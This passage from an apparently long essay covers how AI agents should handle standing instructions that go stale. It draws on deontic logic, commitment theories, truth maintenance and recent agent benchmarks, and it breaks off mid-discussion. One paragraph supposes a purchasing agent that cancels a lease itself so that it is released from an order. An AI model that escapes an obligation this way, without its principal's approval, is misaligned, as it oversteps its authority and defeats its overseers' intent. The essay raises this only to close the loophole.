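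Repairing a breach doesn't turn it into an exception either. Governatori imagines a Privacy Act that forbids collecting personal information without a court order. Destroying the information before looking at it is a defence. The Act also forbids anyone to collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information. An organisation with no court order collects both kinds, then destroys the personal information unread. The defence excuses collecting the personal information but doesn't permit it retroactively, so collecting the medical information was still illegal.

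The same could happen in the warehouse. Suppose the agent is allowed to lend its £4,000 to another buyer in any week when it has permission not to order. A holiday gives it that permission, but forgetting the order and buying the boxes on Monday does not.

The timing of a breach also depends on the kind of obligation. Governatori distinguishes maintenance obligations, which must hold at every moment while in force, from achievement obligations, which need fulfilling only once in that time. The £4,000 limit is a maintenance obligation, so the agent breaches it the moment it overspends. The order itself is an achievement obligation that starts afresh each week, so an agent that still hasn't ordered at noon on Friday hasn't breached it.

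### Chisholm's puzzle

Rule 3 about fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation, an obligation that takes effect when someone has breached another one. Such rules are common, since people often fail in their duties and it matters what they do next, but they are surprisingly hard to formalize. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with the example of a man who ought to go and help his neighbours but doesn't go. He ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and he ought not to tell them if he doesn't.

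These four statements seem consistent. Using *g* for going and *t* for telling, a natural translation is

1. O*g*
2. O(*g* → *t*)
3. ¬*g* → O¬*t*
4. ¬*g*

In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from things that ought to be the case also ought to be the case. Lines 1 and 2 therefore give O*t*, so the man ought to tell his neighbours. Lines 3 and 4 give O¬*t*, so he ought not to. An axiom of the logic rules out such conflicts, so the four lines are inconsistent.

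The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* finds problems with each of several quick repairs. One drops the axiom against conflicts, but a single conflict still makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting line 2 as *g* → O*t* removes the contradiction, but the new line follows trivially from the fact that the man doesn't go. Rewriting line 3 as O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) makes it follow from line 1. Either rewrite makes one of the four statements redundant, although none of them seemed to be.

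Some repairs also lead to what logicians call the pragmatic oddity. Suppose the purchasing agent ought to order boxes and ought to report the failure if it doesn't, and it doesn't order them. In standard deontic logic, the two obligations combine into one, so the agent ought both to order the boxes and to report that it hasn't ordered them.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed separating ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally the man goes and tells his neighbours, but given that he isn't going, his actual obligation is to keep quiet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. It instead treats the two obligations as the same kind, in force at different times. Carmo and Jones published a revised logic in 2022, and *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty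 obligations* (2026) continues work on the problem.

Van der Torre and Tan get both answers by changing which worlds they compare. The best of all possible worlds is one where the man both goes and tells his neighbours he is coming, but once he isn't going, the best world still possible is one where he says nothing. An agent needs both comparisons. On the Saturday after a missed order, comparing what happened with what could have happened shows that the agent is at fault, while comparing only the options it has left shows that it should tell the manager and order on Monday. An agent that made only the second comparison would repair its mistakes without recording that it had made them.

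### Outweighed instructions

In the burst pipe case, the agent did nothing wrong, but the outweighed instruction still counts. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, explains why with the idea of a prima facie duty. An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if no other morally important feature counted against it. If Ross has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by not going, he ought to prevent the accident. But the promise still counts, so he feels compunction, though not shame or repentance, and ought to make it up to his friend somehow.

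An outweighed duty still exists, unlike a cancelled one. Van der Torre and Tan point out that the duty not to have a fence disappears entirely beside a cliff. The owner of a clifftop cottage therefore owes nobody an apology for having one. They contrast this with a promise, which remains a prima facie duty even when keeping it would lead to disaster.

Ross also thinks that breaking a promise is justified only if it would do much more good than keeping it. If keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would do 1,001 for somebody else, he thinks the promise should be kept. An instruction is like a promise in this respect, because the manager makes plans that depend on the boxes. An agent that skipped the order whenever it found a slightly better use for the money would be very hard to plan around.

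Ross has no formula for deciding which duty takes priority. He says one can only study the situation and form a "considered opinion (it is never more)". He replies to critics that people who want to maximise the good are no better off, since they have to compare goods as different as knowledge and pleasure.

The default rules of the previous section can't distinguish an outweighed instruction from one that doesn't apply. The flag Abnormal blocks the order in both cases and doesn't record why. *Reasons as Defaults* (Horty 2012) separates the two cases by treating reasons as the premises of default rules. Let the box instruction be the default *d*₁, "if it is Friday, order", and let *d*₂ be "if there is a flood, spend the money on pumps instead", with *d*₂ taking priority. On the Friday of the flood, both defaults are triggered. *d*₂ defeats *d*₁, but *d*₁ still supplies a reason to order,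 and the agent can report that it has left this reason unmet. On a holiday, a separate rule takes *d*₁ out of consideration. *d*₁ is not triggered, so the agent has no reason to order and nothing to make up for.

Horty also lets default reasoning settle the priorities themselves. "The finance director outranks the manager" can be a default with exceptions, such as matters the director has delegated. The organisation still has to supply these rules, but it needn't fix the whole ranking in advance.

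Donald Nute's defeasible logic is another way to represent instructions with exceptions. Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems* (2008), use a version with three kinds of rule. Strict rules always hold, defeasible rules normally hold, and defeaters can block a conclusion but never establish one. The warehouse closure works as a defeater. A defeasible rule proves its conclusion if it applies and every rule against that conclusion either doesn't apply or loses to a stronger rule. The method is fast because the work grows in proportion to the size of the rule set. In van der Torre and Tan's logic, by contrast, checking an argument can mean trying the premises in every possible order, and ten premises have 3,628,800 orders.

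### Repeal and annulment

Governatori and Rotolo use this logic to study how rules end. In their system, a norm that enters one version of the law stays in every later version unless someone removes it. This applies the common sense law of inertia to rules and explains how an instruction can become stale. Nobody removed the order to guard the snowdrop, so it carried over from one set of sentries to the next.

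A legislature can remove a norm in two ways. Abrogation, or repeal, normally ends the norm's future effects but leaves its past effects in place. Annulment works retroactively, so that the norm counts as never having had any effect. To represent this, Governatori and Rotolo use two timelines, one for the successive versions of the law and one for the dates that each version covers. If the legislature annuls a norm in March, the March version of the law implies that the norm had no effect in January, but the January version stays the same.

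Their worked example has four rules, which could look like this in the warehouse:

1. The standing instruction authorises spending on boxes.
2. Authorised spending with an invoice comes out of the warehouse budget.
3. Spending from the budget requires a report.
4. The end of the quarter requires a report.

The agent has bought boxes, the invoice has arrived and the quarter is ending. If the manager repeals the instruction, last week's purchase remains authorised and still comes out of the budget. If the company annuls the instruction, the purchase was never authorised and shouldn't come out of the budget. But the report is still due, because the quarter is ending.

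The hard part is keeping the report while removing the rest. Governatori and Rotolo first tried methods that ignore time and delete conclusions. Deleting only the annulled rule's direct conclusion left further consequences standing, but deleting everything that followed from it also removed conclusions that had independent support. Rotolo was later less negative in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* (2010), which found that, under some restrictions, revising the rules themselves can capture significant aspects of both kinds of removal.

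Some removals fall between the two. In another of their examples, a 2006 law classes people with incomes below €5,000 as needy, and needy people may live in a council house for free. In 2007, a retroactive repeal removes that definition, a new one lowers the limit to €3,000, and another law gives needy people medical aid. Jurists may argue that someone with an income of €4,000 should keep the house but not get the medical aid. On that reading, the repeal preserves the free housing that came with the old status but prevents that status from producing new effects.

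For the purchasing agent, the difference matters most when an authority condition fails. If the manager leaves in June, last month's orders were still authorised. If it turns out that the manager never had the power to buy boxes, the company may want to treat all the orders as unauthorised. Even then, the agent may not have been at fault. Ross distinguishes the right act from an act that someone can't be blamed for, given what they knew.

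Repeal and annulment both need somebody to act, however, so an agent that looks only for them will go on following a stale instruction.

### Orders that exclude reasons

One objection is that some instructions shouldn't have exceptions. A manager who gives an order has already weighed the considerations and wants the agent to carry it out without weighing them again each time.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed this idea into a theory of orders. In his theory, an order gives its recipient an ordinary reason to obey and also an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain reasons against obeying. In *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, Heuer (2023) quotes Raz's view that exclusionary reasons are crucial to understanding promises, orders and authority.

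Suppose supplier T starts selling the same boxes for £7.50. Buying 320 of them from T would save £160. If the manager's choice of S is exclusionary, the agent shouldn't act on that saving. It may still notice the price and report it, because an exclusionary reason restricts only what the agent acts on.

Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons under objective norms of practical reasoning. But excluding competing reasons differs from giving the order a great deal of weight, because weights add up. A lower price, a faster delivery and a friendlier returns policy might together outweigh an order that none of them could outweigh alone. Exclusion prevents this, which is useful if the agent is likely to misjudge the weights or if somebody has an interest in giving it reasons to switch.

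But Raz held that an order excludes only some of the reasons against following it. The manager's choice of S may exclude small differences in price but not a flood. Some orders should exclude almost every reason, and a company may reasonably forbid an agent to leave its agreed scope however good the reasons seem. But even an order that nothing can outweigh may fail to cover a case, and it can still come to an end. The sentries were right not to treat the cold as a reason to leave their post, but whether there was still a flower to guard was a separate question.

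Managers rarely state which considerations an order excludes. If the manager chose S because it was the cheapest supplier, the agent should act on T's lower price or at least mention it. If the manager chose S to settle a dispute between the two suppliers, the price is irrelevant. The instruction names only S, so the agent can't tell from the wording why the manager chose it.

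## Keeping the reason with the instruction

If the manager stores the reason with the instruction, the agent doesn't have to guess the reason, and the instruction can lapse when the reason no longer applies. Researchers have built versions of this idea into programs since the 1970s, though mostly to manage a program's own beliefs and plans rather than instructions from someone else.

### Goals that depend on a reason

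Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out a logic of when an agent may drop a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly revised version, in which an agent has *p* as a persistent goal relative to *q* if it meets three conditions:

- It believes that *p* is false: BEL ¬*p*.
- It wants *p* to be true at some point: GOAL ◇*p*.
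- It will go on wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* is false: UNTIL [BEL *p* ∨ BEL □¬*p* ∨ BEL ¬*q*] GOAL ◇*p*.

The symbol ◇ means "eventually" and □ means "from now on". The condition *q* is the agent's reason for keeping the goal. Without *q*, the agent is "fanatically" committed and can drop the goal only when it has been achieved or is impossible.

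Let *p* be "this Friday's box order has gone out" and *q* be "the warehouse remains in use". When the company decides to close the warehouse, the order hasn't gone out but still can, so a fanatical agent places it. An agent that has stored *q* as its reason for ordering may drop the order.

The third condition only sets how long the agent has to keep the goal. Once the agent believes that *q* is false, it may drop the goal, but nothing in the definition requires it to. If the order is meant to lapse then, the agent needs an extra rule that deletes the goal.

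The release also depends on what the agent believes, not on whether the warehouse is actually closing. If the landlord's email leaves the agent believing neither *q* nor ¬*q*, the goal stays in force. If the agent takes *q* to mean that the warehouse is in use today, it will keep filling the warehouse until it closes at the end of the month. A better condition would be "The warehouse will stay open long enough to use the boxes."

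*p* needs a date because "the agent has ordered boxes from S" would become true on the first Friday, and the goal would end. In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007), Creel, Menzel and Ioerger address a closely related problem. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because right after the first time it can't believe that it hasn't just done it. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each action to the outcome the agent expects from it. A lumberjack's second chop has a different aim from the first, since it has to cut deeper. In the same way, each Friday can have its own *p*, while a single *q* serves for the whole year.

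Cohen and Levesque also let an agent's intentions depend on what it believes another agent intends, so *q* could be "the manager still wants the boxes". This condition covers far more than the warehouse closing, but it is harder to check because it isn't in the stock records.

An agent that silently drops a goal can cause trouble for whoever relies on it. Levesque and colleagues imagine two drivers, A and B, who agree that A will lead until B knows the way home. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal, but he shouldn't just speed off. In their account of joint commitment, someone who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible acquires a new goal of making sure the other person knows.

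They treat *q* more strictly, since its failure ends a joint commitment only when both parties believe *q* has failed and know that they agree. Taken literally, this rule would require a purchasing agent that learned of the closure before the manager did to keep the order as a goal until it had told the manager. That is a good reason for the agent to tell the manager before Friday. The manager should likewise tell the agent when *q* fails, but with a standing instruction the manager is more likely than the agent to neglect this, because the manager may have stopped thinking about boxes months ago.

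### Intentions that resist reconsideration

Cohen and Levesque were formalizing ideas from the philosopher Michael Bratman. As Leask explains in *GROVE*, Bratman starts from the fact that people have limited time and knowledge and can't work out the best thing to do at every moment. Instead, they settle on partial plans, fill in the details later and ignore options that conflict with those plans. Intentions can only do this job if they are stable, meaning that people don't reopen them without good cause, and reconsidering too often also wastes effort. But people form intentions on incomplete information, so they need to be able to revoke them, and if they reconsider too seldom they get stuck with bad plans.

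A stored reason helps with both halves of this, because the agent can use it to judge which news should make it reconsider the instruction. A lower price from supplier T matters if *q* is "S is the cheapest supplier", but not if *q* is "the warehouse remains in use".

Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, argues that Cohen and Levesque's conditions still make an agent keep intentions it could reasonably drop. Joe intends to go to Mars so that history books will mention him as a pioneer, but gives up the idea when he realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. The trip is still possible and Joe would still like to be famous, so he meets none of the three conditions for dropping an intention. Singh thinks that adding a fourth condition, for goals that have become too demanding, turns the theory into the maxim that one should intend something as long as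 it is useful, which is a tautology. An agent that followed it would have to weigh its intentions at every moment, and would lose the stability that Bratman wanted.

Singh instead treats commitment as an amount, set by the benefit the agent expects from the intention. The agent then needn't reconsider until it has put in well over that amount of effort or has run out of safe ways to proceed that use few resources. Suppose the manager commits £30,000 to the box order. At £2,560 a week, the twelfth order takes the total to £30,720 and prompts a review. This would eventually catch a case like Joe's, but if the company decides to close the warehouse just after the second order, the agent will place ten more before it reconsiders. An agent that stored the reason would react sooner, so it makes sense to use both.

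### Truth maintenance

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records why it holds each belief and withdraws the belief when its support disappears. A belief is "in" if the system currently holds it and "out" if it doesn't, which isn't the same as believing it to be false. Each belief has one or more justifications, and each justification lists some beliefs that must be in and others that must be out. For the box order, two of the entries might be:

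| Belief | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse will stay in use | The lease is running | The board has decided to close the warehouse |
| The Friday order should go out | It is Friday; the warehouse will stay in use | The manager has suspended orders |

The last column works like the justification in one of Reiter's default rules, in that the agent needs no evidence that the board has left the warehouse alone. When news of the closure arrives, the system updates itself in three steps:

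1. "The board has decided to close the warehouse" goes in.
2. "The warehouse will stay in use" needs that belief to be out. It has no other justification, so it goes out.
3. "The Friday order should go out" needs the warehouse to stay in use, so it goes out as well.

The system doesn't have to search its whole memory for things the closure might affect, because the recorded links lead straight to them. This avoids the endless sorting that defeated two of Dennett's robots, but it works only where someone has recorded a link.

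Suppose the company also wants boxes for the move. The order then has a second justification that doesn't depend on the warehouse staying in use, so the order still holds when the first justification fails. Recording justifications therefore preserves the independently supported conclusions that Governatori and Rotolo lost when they deleted everything that followed from an annulled rule.

Doyle also ruled out circular support. Suppose the agent regularly orders boxes because it believes the warehouse is in use, and treats their delivery as evidence for that belief. If the agent has recorded the deliveries as a result of its own orders, the system recognises the circle and doesn't count it as support. If the agent has recorded them as an independent observation, the system can't detect the circle, because part of it runs through the outside world, and the order could go on supporting itself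 after the lease has ended.

If the board changes its mind, the same links bring the order back. The framework in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* allows something similar for goals an agent adopts at someone's request. The agent stays committed unless the requester cancels the goal or the agent comes to believe the goal is impossible, and it may take the goal up again if it later finds that belief was wrong.

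In an agent that runs on a language model, *q* could be a sentence in the agent's notes. The model would then have to detect when a new fact contradicts *q*, and also stop ordering. It might do the first without the second, as GPT-5-mini often did in tests by Sadhu and colleagues. Instead, the model could just keep track of whether *q* still holds, and an ordinary program could block the order if it doesn't.

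### Monitoring the reasons for a plan

A truth maintenance system responds to new information only when it receives it. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) describes a planner that uses recorded reasons to decide which information to look for. It is intended for long planning jobs, such as organising a holiday or a military operation, in which the world may change before the plan is finished. Since the planner can't monitor everything, it monitors only the facts that bear on the choices it has made.

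Suppose a planner would prefer to land a helicopter in Washington, but the weather there is bad, so it chooses Pittsburgh, where the sky is clear. It then monitors the weather in both cities. Fog in Pittsburgh would make the plan unworkable, while a clear sky over Washington would leave it workable but remove the planner's reason for preferring it. Planners had tracked the conditions of their current plans since the early 1970s. Veloso and colleagues added tracking of the alternatives that the planner had rejected.

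When a monitor fires, the planner can respond in three ways. For the box order, they might look like this:

- **Add**: S starts asking for a purchase-order number, so the agent adds the step of getting one.
- **Cut**: Another site sends over 100 spare boxes, so the agent cuts its order from 320 to 220.
- **Jump**: The agent has been planning to order by phone because S's website was down. The site is working again, so the agent goes back to that choice.

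Veloso and colleagues tested the idea in Prodigy, an existing planning system. They gave it artificial problems that took up to 30 steps to solve, and opened a shortcut after 0, 10 or 20 rounds of planning. With monitors, Prodigy found the shortcut and finished sooner, though it saved less time when the shortcut appeared late. In another test, they removed a fact that the plan relied on and that no action could restore. Prodigy switched to a working alternative if it had monitors and produced a faulty plan if it didn't.

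These tests included only changes that a monitor was set up to detect, so the results don't show how many important changes such a planner would miss. The planner also has to decide whether a change is worth acting on, and Veloso and colleagues left that for later work.

A more serious limitation for standing instructions is that the planner's reasons explain how it will reach a goal, but it takes the goal itself as given. These monitors would catch a change to S's ordering site but would miss the landlord's email, because the lease played no part in deciding how to order boxes.

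Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox (2019), in *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents*, extend the approach to the goals themselves. They assume that an agent forms a goal because something didn't match its expectations, and they have it look for events that would explain the mismatch. A purchasing agent that noticed boxes running out and traced this to a seasonal sale could then watch for the sale to end. But in the example, the manager gave the agent its goal and would have to supply the explanation too.

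Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), object that the choice of what to monitor depends heavily on the domain, which makes it hard to build a general theory on such monitors. The objection is partly fair, because although Prodigy generates its monitors automatically, it does so from a description of actions and their preconditions that a person has to write for each new domain.

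### The cost of checking

Tileworld, a simulated robot in a simulated world that changes unpredictably, let researchers study Bratman's question about how often to reconsider experimentally. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette described it in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). In a simplified version that later researchers used, holes appear on a grid, and the agent scores by reaching them before they disappear.

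In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used Tileworld to compare agents with different degrees of commitment. A bold agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsiders at every opportunity. According to Leask, they found that the best degree of commitment depended on how fast the world changed, and that the most effective strategy was to reconsider in response to certain kinds of change. This is encouraging for storing reasons with instructions, because a stored reason gives the agent a short list of changes to respond to.

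Schut and Wooldridge repeated the comparison between bold and cautious agents on a 20-by-20 grid. They varied dynamism, which is roughly the number of steps the world takes for each step the agent takes, from 1 to 80. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent did better beyond that. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 world steps, which at the crossover is about 9 to 34 agent steps. Crossing the grid takes the agent about 20 steps, so the cautious agent began to do better at roughly the point where a hole could easily vanish before the agent reached it.

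When planning was slow, taking four time steps, the cautious agent suffered the most, because it made a new plan after every move.

Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decided at run time whether to move or rethink. It divided the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes that had probably appeared since it last rethought. If its target was closer than the result, it kept going. With an average distance of 10 and two new holes, for example, it would keep going towards a hole 3 squares away but rethink if the hole was 8 squares away. When planning took no time, this agent beat the other two at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

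The adaptive agent had some large advantages over an agent in an office. Schut and Wooldridge told it how fast the world was changing and let it see the whole grid. Looking took no time in their Tileworld, though thinking could. For the purchasing agent, looking is often the slow part, because it has to read documents or take up hours of somebody's time.

*Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* does take the cost of monitoring into account and allows for conditions that fail only temporarily. A traffic jam on a road that the driver won't reach for hours may be no reason to change the route. Similarly, a one-day strike at S on a Tuesday needn't affect an order on Friday.

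A rough calculation shows how the costs trade off for the box order. Suppose it costs £40 to confirm that there is no new import duty on boxes, that the chance of one in any week is 1 in 200, and that each order the agent places without knowing about it costs the company an extra £640. If the agent checks every *k* weeks, the checks cost £40/*k* a week. A duty that comes in between checks affects (*k* − 1)/2 orders on average, which adds

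(1/200) × £640 × (*k* − 1)/2 = £1.60 × (*k* − 1)

a week. The total is lowest at *k* = 5, when it comes to £14.40. Checking every Friday would cost £40 a week and checking once a year would cost about £82. If new duties were four times as likely, the best interval would be about half as long. These figures are invented, and the real difficulty is that few managers could put a number on the chance of a new duty.

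### When the recorded reason is a poor guide

The duty also shows how a recorded reason can be incomplete. An agent that stores only "the warehouse remains in use" has no reason to stop when boxes become 25% more expensive, because the warehouse is still open.

Because of the qualification problem, any *q* that a manager writes down is probably incomplete. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, finds the same is true of people's own intentions, since even those who say they will do something "no matter what" rarely mean that they would die for it. The agent has good reason to reconsider if *q* fails, but something else may be wrong even while *q* holds.

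A recorded reason can also be mistaken. Suppose the manager chose S to settle the suppliers' dispute, but the agent guesses from the prices and records "S is the cheapest" as the reason. When T cuts its price to £7.50, the agent concludes that the reason no longer holds, switches to T and reopens the dispute. It would have done better with no recorded reason. So the agent should also record where each reason came from. If the manager gave a reason that no longer holds, that may be enough to suspend the order, but if the reason was the agent's own guess, the agent should ask the manager first.

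When an instruction has several reasons, the agent needs to know how they combine. Suppose the manager wants the boxes both for storage (*q*₁) and for shipping to customers (*q*₂). If either use alone would justify the order, the right condition is *q*₁ ∨ *q*₂, and the order lapses only when the agent believes that both have ended. If the order makes sense only with both, the condition is *q*₁ ∧ *q*₂, and the order lapses as soon as the agent believes that either has ended. A truth maintenance system would represent the first case as two justifications and the second as one justification with two entries. A manager who only lists the reasons hasn't told the agent which case applies.

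Keeping the goal and cancelling it may both be wrong. If storage accounts for 200 of the 500 boxes and shipping for the other 300, the target should drop to 300 when storage is no longer needed. A condition that can only keep or cancel a goal can't express this, so the agent would also have to record how many boxes each purpose requires.

An agent may also be able to make *q* false itself. Ferrero discusses a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing if the patient is still alive tomorrow. If her intention were only to make the statement "if he is alive, I change his dressing" true, she could fulfill it by killing him. Ferrero answers that an intention whose condition can no longer be met is moot rather than fulfilled, so the nurse would have to decide afresh what to do.

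Cohen and Levesque's definition has a similar loophole, because it releases the agent no matter why *q* is false. A purchasing agent that also handled the company's leases could end the lease on Unit 4 and be released from the box order, just as if the board had closed the warehouse. A designer can close the loophole by adding that the agent isn't released if it made *q* false without the principal's approval.

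## Noticing that circumstances have changed

Recording the reason for the box order helps only if the agent finds out when the reason stops being true. Suppose its notes contain the sentence "The warehouse will stay open long enough to use the boxes", and the landlord's email about Unit 4 arrives on a Tuesday. Before Friday, the agent has to do three things:

1. Observe the change. It has to open the email, although nobody has told it to.
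2. Connect the change to the assumption. It has to see that the end of the lease makes the sentence in its notes doubtful.
3. Change what it does. It has to hold Friday's order or ask the manager, instead of buying 320 boxes as usual.

If the agent fails at any of these, it buys the boxes. Even if it had an independent 90% chance of completing each step, it would complete all three only 73% of the time. Several groups tested language-model agents on parts of this sequence in 2026, but their results are hard to compare because each group did some of the steps for the agent.

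### Looking for changes

A truth maintenance system does nothing until someone enters new information, so something else has to look for that information. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether agents do this during a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent picks an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any task it received earlier is now due. A task might be to take medicine at 21:00 or to book an appointment when a slot opens. Eleven sources of information, including the clock and the inbox, stay hidden unless the agent asks to see them. Eleven updates during the week cancel, reschedule or replace earlier tasks.

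Some tasks depended on checking a hidden source other than the clock. The best of eight set-ups, which automatically reminded the agent every 30 simulated minutes to consider checking, caught 15.8% of them. But agents with these reminders also did many things that weren't due. On a measure that penalises both missed tasks and actions that weren't due, this set-up scored 57.8%, against 65.1% for one that let the agent choose its own reminders. Several of the eight models were small, so these figures may understate how well the strongest agents would do.

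Monitoring is easier when the agent knows what it is waiting for. One task in *SentinelBench* (2026) is to watch a jobs page and apply if a new role mentions Kubernetes, a software tool. The purchasing agent would have a similarly specific condition if the manager had said "stop if the lease ends", but it has only an inbox and hasn't been told what to look for in it.

An agent may also rely on information that has changed since the agent looked it up. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) lists failure to detect a change among the ways agents break down on long tasks. In one of its examples, somebody renames the columns of a database and the agent keeps using the old names in its queries. Some of these queries are invalid, but others return wrong answers without warning.

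### Knowing how much time has passed

A long gap since an instruction was given is a simple sign that circumstances may have changed. People returning from six months' leave usually check what has changed before they resume their work. A language model works from text, and unless somebody includes the date in that text, an instruction from last March looks the same as one from this morning.

In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models look things up again after enough time has passed. They produced 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already used a tool and the user then asked another question after a short, medium or long gap. The subjects ranged from stock markets, which change by the second, to published regulations, which hardly change. People judged whether the agent should use the tool again, and Cheng and colleagues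 kept the cases on which these judges clearly agreed.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55% for agreement with these judgements, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. Timestamps led most models to use tools more often, whether or not people saw a need. The models also used tools more as conversations got longer, which suggests that they were going by the number of messages rather than the time elapsed.

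The models are old now, and the problem was partly fixable even then. A general reminder that time passes had almost no effect, but a prompt with worked examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially, and targeted training produced large gains in small open models.

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how long their own work would take. Over 68 tasks, GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Estimates for longer tasks with tools were off by a factor of 5 to 10, and GPT-4o reported "30 seconds" for tasks that had run for ten minutes. Garikaparthi's explanation is that a model can read a timestamp but has no access to its own speed.

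This matters less for standing instructions than it might seem, because an ordinary program can subtract one date from another and tell the purchasing agent that fifty weeks have gone by. It is harder for the agent to know what to do with that number. Cheng and colleagues also gave models the elapsed time directly, and the models' decisions improved very little.

### Connecting a change to an old assumption

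An agent that has read the landlord's email still has to work out that an email about a lease affects an order for boxes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with 400 scenarios. In each, a user makes a remark that a later one puts out of date without explicitly contradicting it. The two remarks appear in a conversation of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words), most of it irrelevant.

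The scenarios contain two types of conflict. In a co-referential conflict, both remarks concern the same thing. For example, a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up the utilities in a new flat in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the later remark concerns something else but affects whether the earlier one still holds. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The user doesn't bring up cycling, but an assistant should stop suggesting it for a while. The landlord's email would create a propagated conflict.

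Chao and colleagues then put three questions to the model, separately. For the cyclist, they would be roughly these:

- Does the user still commute by bike? This asks outright whether the old fact holds.
- Since the user rides every day, can you draw up a maintenance plan for the bike? This presupposes the old fact.
- Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? This is a plain request that mentions neither remark.

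The best plain model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time overall, and GPT-5.4 was right 15.7% of the time. The table also includes CUPMEM, a memory system that Chao and colleagues built on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Type of conflict | Asked outright | Old fact presupposed | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Co-referential | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Propagated | 69% | 14% | 55% |
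| GPT-4o-mini | Co-referential | 30% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Propagated | 9.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CUPMEM | Co-referential | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| CUPMEM | Propagated | 89% | 75% | 43% |

Gemini's fall from 92% to 30% is the most worrying result for standing instructions. The model could nearly always work out that the old fact no longer held, but it usually accepted a question that assumed it did. Standing instructions contain the same kind of assumption. "Bring the warehouse to 500" presupposes that the warehouse is still worth filling, and the agent returns to that wording every Friday.

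Some of the expected answers are debatable, though. In one scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot. The model is supposed to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be visiting relatives in Arizona, so a careful assistant would ask whether they had moved.

Storing memories in a separate program mostly didn't help. Chao and colleagues tried five such programs, and the best, LightMem, reached 17.8%. When a new remark came in, LightMem retrieved the outdated memory in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update, leaving old and new versions stored together. LightMem often retrieved the new remark when asked a question, but when the question presupposed the old fact, it still failed in 99% of those cases.

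CUPMEM tackles the conflict when the new remark arrives, before anyone asks a question. It works like this:

1. It files each memory under a heading in a fixed two-level scheme.
2. When a remark arrives, it extracts what has changed and gathers the old memories that might be affected. It looks under the same heading, under headings to which the change could spread, and at a few other memories from the whole store. A broken leg should lead it from health to commuting.
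3. A language model then decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current state is unknown.
4. When a question comes, only memories still marked as active can support the answer. If the question presupposes a stale one, the system blocks the premise.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMEM resembles Doyle's truth maintenance system, except that nobody has to record the link between legs and bicycles in advance.

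CUPMEM is weakest on the plain request, where it scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini. Of the three questions, this one is closest to an agent's usual work, when nobody mentions the old fact. So CUPMEM is good at rejecting false premises but much less good at adjusting a routine unprompted. A company that wanted to use it would probably also need a different set of headings, since Chao and colleagues designed theirs for a user's personal life.

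### Notes that go out of date

Keeping both versions, as LightMem does, is risky because an old fact can mislead a model even when the new one is beside it. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. With the latest fact and three unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact cut its accuracy to 44.6%. The larger Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. In every new mistake, the model answered with the old fact.

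General knowledge may explain part of this. In one example, the older statement correctly says that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the newer one says Thomas Kyd did. The models may have answered "Beaumarchais" because the fact was in their training data, not because they handle updates poorly.

An agent's own notes can mislead it in a similar way. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had two small models tidy a set of files by moving the unlocked ones and leaving the locked ones alone. A background job sometimes toggles a file's lock and announces which file it was, but not whether the file is now locked. An agent that has noted "beta.log is unlocked" and then reads that beta.log's lock was toggled has enough information to conclude that the file is now locked.

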